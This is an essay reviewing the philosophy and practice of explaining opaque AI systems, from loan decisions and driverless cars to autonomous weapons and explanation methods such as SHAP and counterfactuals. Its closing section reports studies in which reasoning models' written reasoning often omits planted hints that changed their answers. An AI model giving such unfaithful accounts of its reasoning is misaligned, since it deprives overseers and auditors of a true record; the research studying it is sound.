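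Parts of the argument do apply to the arrangements that put the car on that road before the collision. Streets are no easier to avoid than banks, and the authority that licenses driverless cars exposes everyone to some risk. Residents have an interest in being heard on where the cars may drive, how fast, and how safe they must first prove to be. To take part, they need the proposed rule and the reasons for it, as the public did with net neutrality. They also have an interest in being able to plan. If the cars are slow to detect children who step out between parked vans, parents need to be told, and this is the kind of population-level causal information that Vredenburgh thinks institutions should supply. Testing could reveal the delay even if no one understood the network.

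Lazar's argument applies more directly to self-driving cars because it does not depend on Molly being a decision subject. A company that decides how much room its fleet gives pedestrians is setting a norm for public space, and if that amounts to governing, the public may ask who authorised it and on what grounds. Similarly, he argues that an army owes an explanation of its AI-assisted decisions to the elected representatives of the people in whose name it fights, though not to the adversaries those decisions harm. In both cases the duty concerns policies and chains of authority far more than individual outputs. Self-driving cars also partly meet his conditions for tolerating opacity. The public can measure whether the cars are safe because collisions are observable, unlike the crimes a detained defendant might have committed if released. However, a company that profits from faster journeys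 does not share all of a pedestrian's interests.

Molly's family will still want to know what happened in those two seconds. Their claim to an answer is as strong as any refused applicant's, but it rests on the harm and the need to establish who is responsible. The sensor record, the test results and the name of whoever approved the software for that road may satisfy that claim even if the network's interpretation of the scene remains unexplained.

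## Whether a reliable system needs to be explained

If sensor records and test results can satisfy Molly's family, they may also satisfy everyone else with a stake in an autonomous system. Several philosophers hold that a system that gives correct results often enough is fit for use, even where mistakes are costly, and that explanations of its outputs are welcome but not necessary. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) traces their position to the view that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is the criminal trial. Defence lawyers, impartial judges and the presentation of evidence make courts more likely to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and on this view a verdict that follows from this procedure is justified even if it later proves mistaken.

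### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on an accurate diagnostic program they can't explain, just as they have often used treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before pharmacologists found its mechanism, and they were justified because they had evidence that it relieved pain. London also argues that choosing a less accurate program because it can be explained would violate doctors' duty to prevent harm, since it would miss more disease and send more healthy people for needless tests.

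London limits the claim to fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood. There, an explanation of the program's output would list correlations that no doctor could assess, so patients would gain little from it.

Holding a diagnostic program to the same standard as aspirin would also require more than a measure of accuracy, because drug trials measure whether patients get better. A program's accuracy usually means how often its outputs match the correct labels on a set of stored cases, which is more like showing that a drug works in a test tube. To apply the drug standard, a hospital would run a trial in which some doctors used the program and others did not, and compare how many of their patients recovered.

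London's argument also assumes that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy. Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that looked for a clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy and found none, so the duty to prevent harm does not necessarily favour the opaque program.

### What "reliable" has to mean

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma turned the appeal to reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism. It is named after the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. People can know by looking that there is a tree in the garden without knowing any optics. Similarly, if a program is reliable, an oncologist may trust the chemotherapy dose it recommends. Durán and Jongsma write that their answer to opacity "makes no attempts to solve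 it".

Their standard for a "reliable" system requires more than a high test score. Durán later specified that people must have designed, coded, used and maintained the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", which come from formal methods, performance measures, expert competence and the research culture of the field. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test, but it fails the standard because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality.

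This makes the theory more plausible, but it also requires some of the understanding that the theory was supposed to do without. Experts can reject the face program because its only input is faces. A network that reads whole chest scans is harder to judge, because radiologists know that scans contain good evidence of tumours, but the network may have learned to recognise the scanner in the cancer ward instead. To rule this out, someone has to find out what the network responds to or test it on scans from many other hospitals. The theory works best where such testing is possible.

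Testing of this kind can require a very large number of trials. If a system's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no misses, and want to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, need this chance to be at most 0.05, which makes n roughly 3/p. For the vision system imagined earlier, which misses one pedestrian in a hundred thousand, that is 300,000 encounters without a miss. The encounters must also resemble those on the streets where the car will drive. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway. No amount of daytime driving would have exposed this mistake, and an explanation of the software's daytime outputs might not have exposed it either.

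A theory of justified belief also does not settle how people may act on that belief. An oncologist may have every reason to think a dose is correct and still wrong her patient by giving it without consent. Buijsman draws this distinction. His argument concerns the use of opaque systems, and he does not dispute reliabilism as an account of knowledge.

### Discrimination without an explanation

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan examines the reasons for wanting interpretable systems in turn. Some people want interpretability so that those who act on an output have a justification for it. She answers, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that a reliable process provides that justification. Others want it in order to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that auditors can detect bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that engineers can reduce it without an interpretable model.

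Comparing a system's error rates between groups can reveal a problem that explanations of its individual decisions might miss. Software that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign outperformed dermatologists overall, but this comparison showed that it did poorly on patients with dark skin. A list of the features behind any one classification would probably have seemed unobjectionable, because the software didn't count skin colour against these patients and was just less accurate at classifying their moles.

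The method has limits. An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to and which outputs were wrong, and it is hard to establish whether a refused loan was a mistake. If she finds that the bank refuses more applicants from one part of town, she still has to establish whether the network is responding to their debts or to their postcode. She can do much of this by comparing applicants with equal debts, without examining the network's internal workings, but she is then using statistics to look for an explanation.

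Krishnan also suggests that when a person disagrees with a system, knowing which features the system considered is enough for her to decide how to combine its output with her own judgement. Buijsman finds this unlikely, since people who received lists of these features in experiments did little or no better than people without them.

### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explainable AI mistakenly places the requirement on the system. He thinks that some decisions require explanations, whoever or whatever makes them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because hitting harms someone, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. It would be absurd to conclude from this that children must be explicable.

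This reasoning exempts many opaque software systems from the requirement. A network that detects credit card fraud locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, so a false alarm is annoying but the customer can correct it. Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. More people would die if emergency services refused to use it because its decisions can't be explained.

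Robbins is nonetheless stricter than London. He concludes that opaque machine learning should not be used for any decision that requires an explanation, such as the refusal of a loan. He would leave those decisions to people or to programs with hand-written rules. In effect, he holds that explainability is necessary, but only for this class of decisions.

It is hard to say which decisions need no explanation. Robbins includes the mole classifier's decisions, because the only consequence of a "malignant" label is a biopsy. But the classifier also labels moles benign, and a patient with a melanoma may go home because of that label. Robbins also says that a caller is no worse off than before if the emergency software misses a cardiac arrest, but he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. In both cases, the harm depends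 on how people use the output, which can't be determined from the decision alone.

Small decisions can also do harm collectively. One locked card is trivial, but a fraud detector that keeps locking the cards of customers who send money to one country treats those customers badly as a group. No single decision would seem to require an explanation, though the bank's policy would. Robbins is right that calling something AI does not settle whether it needs explaining, but he considers decisions individually, which is too narrow for systems that make millions of them.

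### Robbins's dilemma

His other argument concerns decisions that do need an explanation. It assumes that the purpose of explaining them is to keep a person in control, able to accept, challenge or overrule what the system has done. The explanation is therefore for the user of the system, such as the loan officer. An applicant who learns that her ratio of debt to income counted against her may have no idea whether it was high enough to matter. (Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy gives the applicant a claim of her own, which this assumption leaves out.) Robbins then reasons as follows:

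1. An explanation gives the user control only if she can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. She can tell this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for this kind of decision.
3. If people already know that, engineers can write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program.
4. A rule-based program is transparent from the start, so machine learning is unnecessary.

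An explanation of a system is useful only to people who know which considerations are acceptable, but those people don't need the system. Robbins calls this a catch-22.

The argument fails at the third step. People can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count or how they interact. Loan officers may agree that income, debts, savings and payment history are all proper to consider, but not know how many missed payments should outweigh a large deposit. Machine learning can find those weights in past loans. It can even find them for a simple points formula that is easy to follow, so the dilemma is wrong to exclude a system that is both learned from data and understandable.

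People can also recognise a bad reason without having a list of the good ones. Robbins imagines a program that rejects a loan applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Even someone who could not write a lending policy can see that this is unacceptable. A user who can veto bad reasons has some of the control that Robbins wants, even if she could not replace the program.

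Knowledge of which features matter is hardest to turn into a rule when the data are images or sound. A dermatologist knows that a mole's irregular border is relevant and that a ruler beside it in the photograph is not, so she could reject a diagnosis that depended on the ruler. But nobody could use her knowledge to write a rule that finds irregular borders from the colour values of a million pixels, which is why engineers turned to machine learning.

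Robbins anticipates the reply that explanations might reveal considerations nobody had thought of. Suppose a diagnostic program relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell at once whether this was acceptable, but they could test it and, if it held up, add it to a rule-based program. He says such explanations advance knowledge but do not justify the decision at hand. This holds for eye colour, which is easy to name and measure, but not for patterns that a network detects and nobody can put into words.

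Only the first half of the dilemma still holds. An explanation doesn't help someone who has no standard for judging it. Robbins's example is a program that gives a reason for every brushstroke in a modern painting. Regulators who require explanations therefore have to ask whether the recipients know enough to use them.

### A double standard for machines

London supports his case with the familiar argument that machines shouldn't have to explain their decisions better than people do, since people do it poorly. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan developed this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They reviewed evidence that human decision-making also has serious transparency problems, and argued that some proposals for regulating AI set an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because their supporters overestimate how transparent people are. People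 justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, and nobody asks them to describe their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that a program's decisions should be explained in the same way, and that it is usually a mistake to ask for an account of its internal architecture.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They also discuss the consequences for automated transport and other fields.

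Driving does suggest some reasons for asking more of machines. People know roughly how other people go wrong. A driving examiner can assume that a candidate who stops at ten traffic lights will not mistake the moon for one, because examiner and candidate see the world in much the same way. The examiner cannot assume this of a neural network, and so needs evidence about how it works. Mistakes are also more widely shared among cars with the same software, which will all misread the same scene, than among human drivers, whose bad habits vary.

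These reasons justify asking for more evidence about machines, but that evidence need not be an explanation. A regulator could respond to the risk of shared faults by requiring more testing or by limiting how many cars may run the same version. The reasons also have little force in the applicant's case, because on Vredenburgh's account she has the same claim to be told why she was refused whether a program or a loan officer made the decision.

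Buijsman adds that human explanations work mainly as justifications that others can examine. A doctor's stated reasons for a diagnosis may not accurately describe how she reached it, but her colleagues can still check them against the patient's symptoms and decide whether they agree. He thinks people probably developed the practice of explaining important decisions because it improved those decisions, since they would otherwise have saved themselves the effort. A program that gives no reasons for its outputs would lack such a justification, which a doctor provides even when she is mistaken about her own thinking.

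### When an accurate system gives worse results

In his main argument, Buijsman accepts the critics' premise that outcomes are what matter, but objects that they have measured the wrong ones. In high-risk settings, an overseer usually considers the system's output and makes the decision that counts for the person affected.

A program's accuracy can differ considerably from the accuracy of the final decisions made with it. Suppose a program makes a yes-or-no recommendation that is right with probability a. The overseer accepts a proportion p of its correct outputs and overrules a proportion q of its wrong ones. The share of correct final decisions is ap + (1 − a)q. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer accepts 80 per cent of its correct outputs and overrules 40 per cent of its wrong ones, only 76 per cent of the final decisions are correct. Suppose a less accurate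 program, right 85 per cent of the time, gives reasons that are easy to check. If the overseer accepts 95 per cent of its correct outputs and overrules half of its wrong ones, about 88 per cent of the final decisions are correct. These figures are invented, but experiments that Buijsman reviews have found people both ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice.

Buijsman's other argument concerns what happens after a mistake. An applicant who objects that the bank had the wrong data or lacked a relevant fact needs to know only what data it used, but to object to the reasoning, she needs to know what the reasoning was. One proposal would avoid this by letting people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal, which the bank would test against its own. Buijsman replies that with an opaque system nobody is sure where the present line is. He adds that even if another system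 would have accepted her, that alone is no reason to switch to it, because the bank has to know what the present system got wrong.

The same holds for engineers who want to prevent the mistake from recurring. They can guess why software confused the moon with a traffic light, but most faults are subtler. Buijsman admits that the hope of precise repairs may be "to some extent wishful thinking", because engineers can do little to a network except retrain it on more or different data. He sees some promise in research that isolates the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, although changing those parts can have unintended effects.

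Critics of explainability have a good reply to the argument about overseers. In the example above, the opaque program would have been right 90 per cent of the time unsupervised, which beats both supervised arrangements. An overseer who catches 40 per cent of its mistakes improves the results only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about 4.4 per cent of its correct outputs. Someone who cares only about outcomes could therefore conclude that the program should run without an overseer. Buijsman assumes that there will be one, because European law and common practice require human oversight of high-risk systems. His argument shows that the accuracy of a supervised program does not settle whether it needs to be explained, but it does not show that oversight is worth having.

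He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He accepts, too, that existing methods of explanation have mostly failed to help overseers; he thinks this is because they do not give people a real understanding of the system. The case for explainability is thus partly a case for something engineers cannot yet supply, and a strict requirement would rule out most advanced systems in high-risk settings.

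### Roles in which an opaque system needs no explanation

Buijsman wants to avoid that result. He proposes that institutions should be able to explain their final decisions. He says they can often do so while using an opaque system, as long as the system's output is not itself the decision or close to it. He gives three examples.

A health insurer uses a program to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough, and checks a sample of these payments to keep the program accurate. An employee assesses all other claims without the program's help. Whenever the insurer denies a claim, therefore, a person has considered it and can give reasons. The automatic payments depend only on the program's reliability, and the people who receive them have nothing to contest.

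Researchers built a system to help doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests hypotheses and recommends the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has the condition. Doctors then reach a diagnosis from test results they know how to read, and can explain it without mentioning the system.

In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. A flag from either led to further examination. This arrangement saved a great deal of work and detected more cancers. The radiologist did not see the AI's output first, so trusting it too much or too little could not affect her judgement.

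These designs are attractive because they avoid the choice between banning opaque systems and trusting them. But they move the unexplained step earlier, where it can still matter. A woman flagged only by the AI system may spend anxious weeks waiting for results, and nobody can tell her why it flagged her. If the sepsis system fails to recommend the one test that would have revealed the infection, the doctors will be able to explain their diagnosis fully, but it will be wrong. Buijsman notes that the design depends on doctors keeping the skill to choose tests themselves. The insurer's program could pay people in some districts within minutes and make people in others wait for an employee. Those who wait have no refusal to contest, though they might well have grounds for complaint. Krishnan's comparison of outcomes across groups could reveal the difference in treatment.

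The proposal also requires a person to make the final decision and time to make it, and a driverless car has neither. The software's interpretation of the scene directly determines whether the car brakes, so the output and the decision cannot be separated. A regulator would have to judge the car mainly by its reliability or keep it off the road.

### Whether weapons must be explainable

Autonomous weapons raise the same problem in its most serious form. They select and attack targets without further human intervention, so nobody makes a separate final decision that could be explained without explaining the weapon. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, has proposed a legal requirement that such weapons be explicable. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that opacity makes it hard to predict what a weapon will do and to hold anyone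 accountable for it. The requirement would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give governments a standard for reviewing weapons under development, and make it easier to judge how armed forces used the weapons that remained lawful.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that existing law already excludes some opaque weapons. Its argument starts from the ban on indiscriminate weapons, those that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit. Commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. If the weapon's workings prevent them from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, they cannot make that assessment, and the ICRC considers using it "tantamount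 to blind firing". The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation.

This argument depends mostly on prediction. A commander who can predict what a weapon will strike can direct it and limit its effects, even if she cannot explain how its software recognises a tank. An explanation available only after a strike does not limit that strike's effects. The argument supports requiring explainability to the extent that people need explanations to predict a weapon's behaviour.

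Diplomats have drafted rules that require explainability and rules that do not. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, governments provisionally agreed that users must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. They also asked for realistic testing, trained personnel, understandable interfaces, and measures to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. The draft does not use the word "explainable". By the summer of 2026, the group's draft report included a paragraph that, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

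The group adopted its final report in September. Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article sympathetic to a treaty. In November a review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains undecided.

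In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) doubts that explainability should be so prominent. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles have long homed in on radar emissions, and ships carry guns that fire at incoming objects based on the objects' speed and heading. Soldiers need to know when these weapons work and when they don't. Wood accepts that future weapons will include opaque networks, but asks who would use an explanation of their outputs, and when.

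If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation in advance would have to list every combination of target, angle, temperature and light that might affect the result, which is too much for anyone to use. If a person does supervise the weapon, she may have only seconds to read an explanation. A short one may leave out the factor that matters, and she would need to be an engineer as well as a soldier to understand a full one. Wood also fears that commanders would treat explainability as a "check box" and put barely trained people in charge of any explainable system.

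Wood would rather have each system work with a dedicated handler, as combat dogs do. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with the dog knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist with a better theory of dogs would predict that dog's behavior less well. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts that he could teach a stranger to do so by describing them. He also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew trusted the ship's combat system too much and had a poor interface to it, and Wood argues that explaining the system's processes would not have addressed the cause.

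The comparison with dogs has a weakness that Wood does not discuss. A dog stays the same dog, whereas a software update can change a weapon overnight, before its handler has had time to learn the changes. An army can also install the same network in thousands of weapons, and a handler's knowledge of one weapon gives no protection against a fault they all share.

Testing is also a poor way to establish that a weapon will be reliable in war. Medical trials take place in conditions close to those of ordinary treatment, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers did not think of. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other deceptions among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. London's argument is therefore much weaker for weapons than for medicine. If engineers know that a weapon recognises tanks by their heat, they can work out that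 a burning bus might deceive it, and test for this before the weapon kills anyone by mistake.

Wood agrees that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design weapons and investigate their failures. Much of what Article 36 wants from its requirement would also happen before deployment, when governments review a weapon. They still disagree about a weapon that has behaved predictably in every test but that nobody can explain. Article 36's rule might prohibit it, while Wood would let a trained handler take it into battle. Wood assumes throughout that armed forces act in good faith and test their weapons as hard as they can. Lawmakers cannot assume this, and a government that wanted to deploy a poorly tested weapon would find it easier to claim that the weapon was predictable than to show reviewers how it chose its targets.

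## Whether explanations describe what the system did

Reviewers who ask how a weapon chose its targets need a true answer, and so does an applicant who asks why the bank refused her. A clear and plausible explanation may still misdescribe what produced the output. Readers can rarely tell, because they see only the output and the explanation. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on cases where they know part of what produced the output, often because they planted a clue themselves.

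Engineers explain outputs in four main ways. They estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to the output, look for a change in the input that would reverse the output, have a language model write out its reasoning, or study the network's internal activity.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Suppose the bank's network gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the woman scores 0.8. Feature attribution assigns each fact about her a share of that score. A popular method called SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the facts in her application, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the score the network would give without any information about her.

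Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the score when the network has only the features in the set S. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible orders of adding features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The share is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders.

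Suppose only two features matter, a short job history and a large debt. The score is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with the job history alone, 0.3 with the debt alone, and 0.8 with both. If the job history comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.5. Its share is the average, 0.4. The debt contributes 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. The bank would tell the applicant that her short job history was the main reason.

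But a network can't leave an input blank, so someone has to decide what to put in place of a fact the network isn't given. Software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants, and there are several accepted ways of choosing them. The bank might use typical values for all its applicants, or only for those of the woman's age, who have shorter job histories and smaller debts. Compared with applicants her age, her job history stands out less and her debt stands out more.

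| What replaces a missing fact | Neither | Job history only | Debt only | Both | Share of job history | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values for all applicants | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Typical values for her age group | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the job history contributes 0.1 or 0.2 and the debt contributes 0.4 or 0.5. The main "reason" has changed even though the network, the application and the decision are the same.

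Neither calculation contains an error. One explains why she scored higher than applicants in general, and the other explains why she scored higher than people of her age. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies certain reasonable conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that a feature that never changes the score gets nothing. However, those conditions apply only once someone has chosen v, and they don't help with that choice. A letter that names job history but not the comparison leaves out something the applicant needs, and a bank could pick whichever comparison gave the more convenient reason. Developers can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading.

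The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. The 20 facts in the bank's applications can form 1,048,576 possible sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Exact results are quick to compute for some kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees.

### How attributions fared in tests

LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula describes how the model behaves for applications similar to this one. Pathak (2026) points out in *TRACE* that because the alterations are random, the same decision can get a qualitatively different explanation each time the software runs.

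Krishna, Han and colleagues studied conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had seen methods contradict one another in their own work. They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, covering criminal records, credit, news articles and photographs. For each pair of methods, they measured how many of the top features matched and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting their favourite method.

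Disagreement between two explanations does not show which of them is unfaithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks reproduced those labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images, which was possible only through memorisation.

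Some maps changed as they should. Others, including those from a method called guided backpropagation, barely changed, because the method mostly traced the edges of objects regardless of what the network had learned. On such a map of a chest scan, a radiologist would see an outline of the lungs and might well conclude that the network had relied on the lungs. A method that passes the test may still be unfaithful in other ways, since the test rules out only explanations that don't depend on what the network learned.

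In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal faults that people do not already suspect. They trained networks to rely on a false clue that they had added to the images. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know what the clue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a network relied on a false clue when it did not. These results weaken one of the main practical arguments for explanations, that they will reveal when a network has learned the wrong thing, such as recognising the hospital's scanner instead of the tumour.

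There are also mathematical limits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) supports these methods but lists the evidence against them, including a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. The loan example suggests why, since a share of 0.4 for job history compares the applicant with some typical person, who may be very different from her. That comparison does not determine whether one more year in her job would lower her score, because a complicated network can respond to small changes quite differently from large ones. Bilodeau and colleagues found that methods designed for one specific question could do much better. Oh also cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both simple and faithful, so no practical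 method can guarantee them.

Pathak followed a fraud detection system through a year of use, in which it checked 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46 per cent accuracy. Pathak scored its explanations on how much of the output the leading features accounted for, whether SHAP and LIME ranked the features alike, and whether similar decisions got similar explanations over time. By the end, 23 per cent of decisions had no explanation that met the required score, and the proportion was 62 per cent in the category with the greatest regulatory risk. Pathak chose the weights in this score and studied only one system, and none of the three measures compares an explanation with the network's actual computation. But the case suggests that explanations can get worse as customers' behaviour changes, even while every measure of accuracy looks good.

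### Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of missing facts. The software starts with the refused application, x, and searches for an application x′ that the network would accept and that differs from x as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell express the search as minimising

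λ (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the network's score for the altered application, y is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. Raising λ makes reaching the target more important than staying close to the original.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5, and the search finds that the woman would score 0.49 if her debt were a fifth smaller. The bank has run the network on that altered application, so it knows the smaller debt would have avoided the refusal. The explanation is faithful in this narrow sense, and she can use it. Investigators could do something similar in Molly's case by replaying the car's sensor record with the girl in a lighter coat. If the simulated car then braked in time, the dark coat was among the causes of the collision.

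The answer is true but covers very little. Two more years in her job might also have been enough, and which change counts as "closest" depends on how many pounds of debt the distance measure equates with a year of work. The answer also does not show how the network weighs debt in general. Pathak notes that Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided revealing the model's logic, which suits a company that wants to protect its model but not an auditor who wants to examine it.

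The network may also accept x′ because of a quirk. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual "unjustified" if no real, correctly classified case supports it. This may happen when x′ combines facts that never occurred together in the training data. The woman could still get her loan by following the advice, at least until the bank retrains its network, but she would be wrong to infer that people like x′ repay their loans.

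### Models that need no separate explanation

Because of such problems, Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which provide their own explanations. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and discard the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for only 90 per cent of applicants, an applicant can't tell whether it is right for her.

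Rudin argues that following this rule usually does not make predictions much worse when the data have meaningful features, such as debts and prior convictions. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and found it about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. Such results are to be expected when many quite different models fit the data almost equally well, because at least one of them is likely to be simple.

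This argument is very strong in the loan applicant's case. It fits the accuracy studies that Buijsman cites, and it means a bank can rarely claim that it must choose between good predictions and faithful explanations. A regulator could reasonably ask the bank to try an interpretable model first and to prove that this model was worse.

Rudin's case is weaker for camera images, where a single pixel has no meaning. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images and display the matches, so a user can see which wing or beak led to a bird's identification. But the matches come from a neural network, and two patches it scores as similar may not look alike to a person. The same problem would arise with the software in the car that hit Molly. No language model simple enough for a person to follow is nearly as capable as the leading ones.

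### Explanations as idealisations

Oh objects that Rudin's standard would rule out much of science. Physicists learn about real slopes from models of frictionless ones, and those models are accepted even though they are strictly false. Under the standard Oh calls "bounded factivity", an explanation may simplify as long as its users know where it stops being accurate and test what follows from it. An interpretable model also simplifies the world, even if it doesn't simplify another model. On this view, someone who accepts a points formula as a rough picture of borrowers can't consistently reject an explanation for being a rough picture of a network.

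Oh's example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. They trained networks to recognise diabetic tissue and used attribution methods to indicate which parts of the images mattered. The best network relied more on nerve tissue and two other cell types than on the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The researchers went back to the tissue instead of treating this as a finding about diabetes. They measured distances and densities, and controlled for age, sex and body mass. In patients with diabetes, the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells, which suggested a new hypothesis about how the disease develops.

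An unfaithful explanation would have done little harm there, because the measurements would have exposed it and the researchers would have lost only some time. The refused applicant has no way to run such a test. For her, the process ends with the bank's letter, and she has asked about the network that refused her, not about what makes borrowers repay in general. Oh separates these two questions and limits the defence to scientific uses, setting aside what institutions owe people. Oh also admits having no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

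Part of the defence can still help her, because Oh points out that researchers can question a network far more systematically than they can question a human expert. If the bank's letter cites her short job history as the reason, the bank can check by rerunning her application with a longer one. By repeating this for a large sample of letters, the bank could estimate an error rate for its explanations, much as testing gives one for decisions. A bank that published this rate would give its customers approximations with known limits, which is all Oh asks of scientists.

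### Written reasoning

Language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents, can explain their answers in ordinary prose. Some, called reasoning models, write at length before they answer. This text, often called the chain of thought, can influence the answer because each new word depends on the words before it, unlike an explanation that a separate program adds later. But the network does a great deal of computation to produce each word, and the text does not show that computation, so it can omit whatever determined the answer.

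Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning describes what it did by planting hints in questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. One kind gave a professor's opinion, another gave an answer the model had supposedly chosen earlier, and another presented the answer as leaked information. If a model's answer changed to match the hint, the hint had presumably caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning would have included it.

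The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of such cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest for those about an earlier answer, at 35.5 per cent, and next lowest for the professor's opinion, at 53.9 per cent. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor who checked only the harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how often the model's reasoning acknowledged hints in general.

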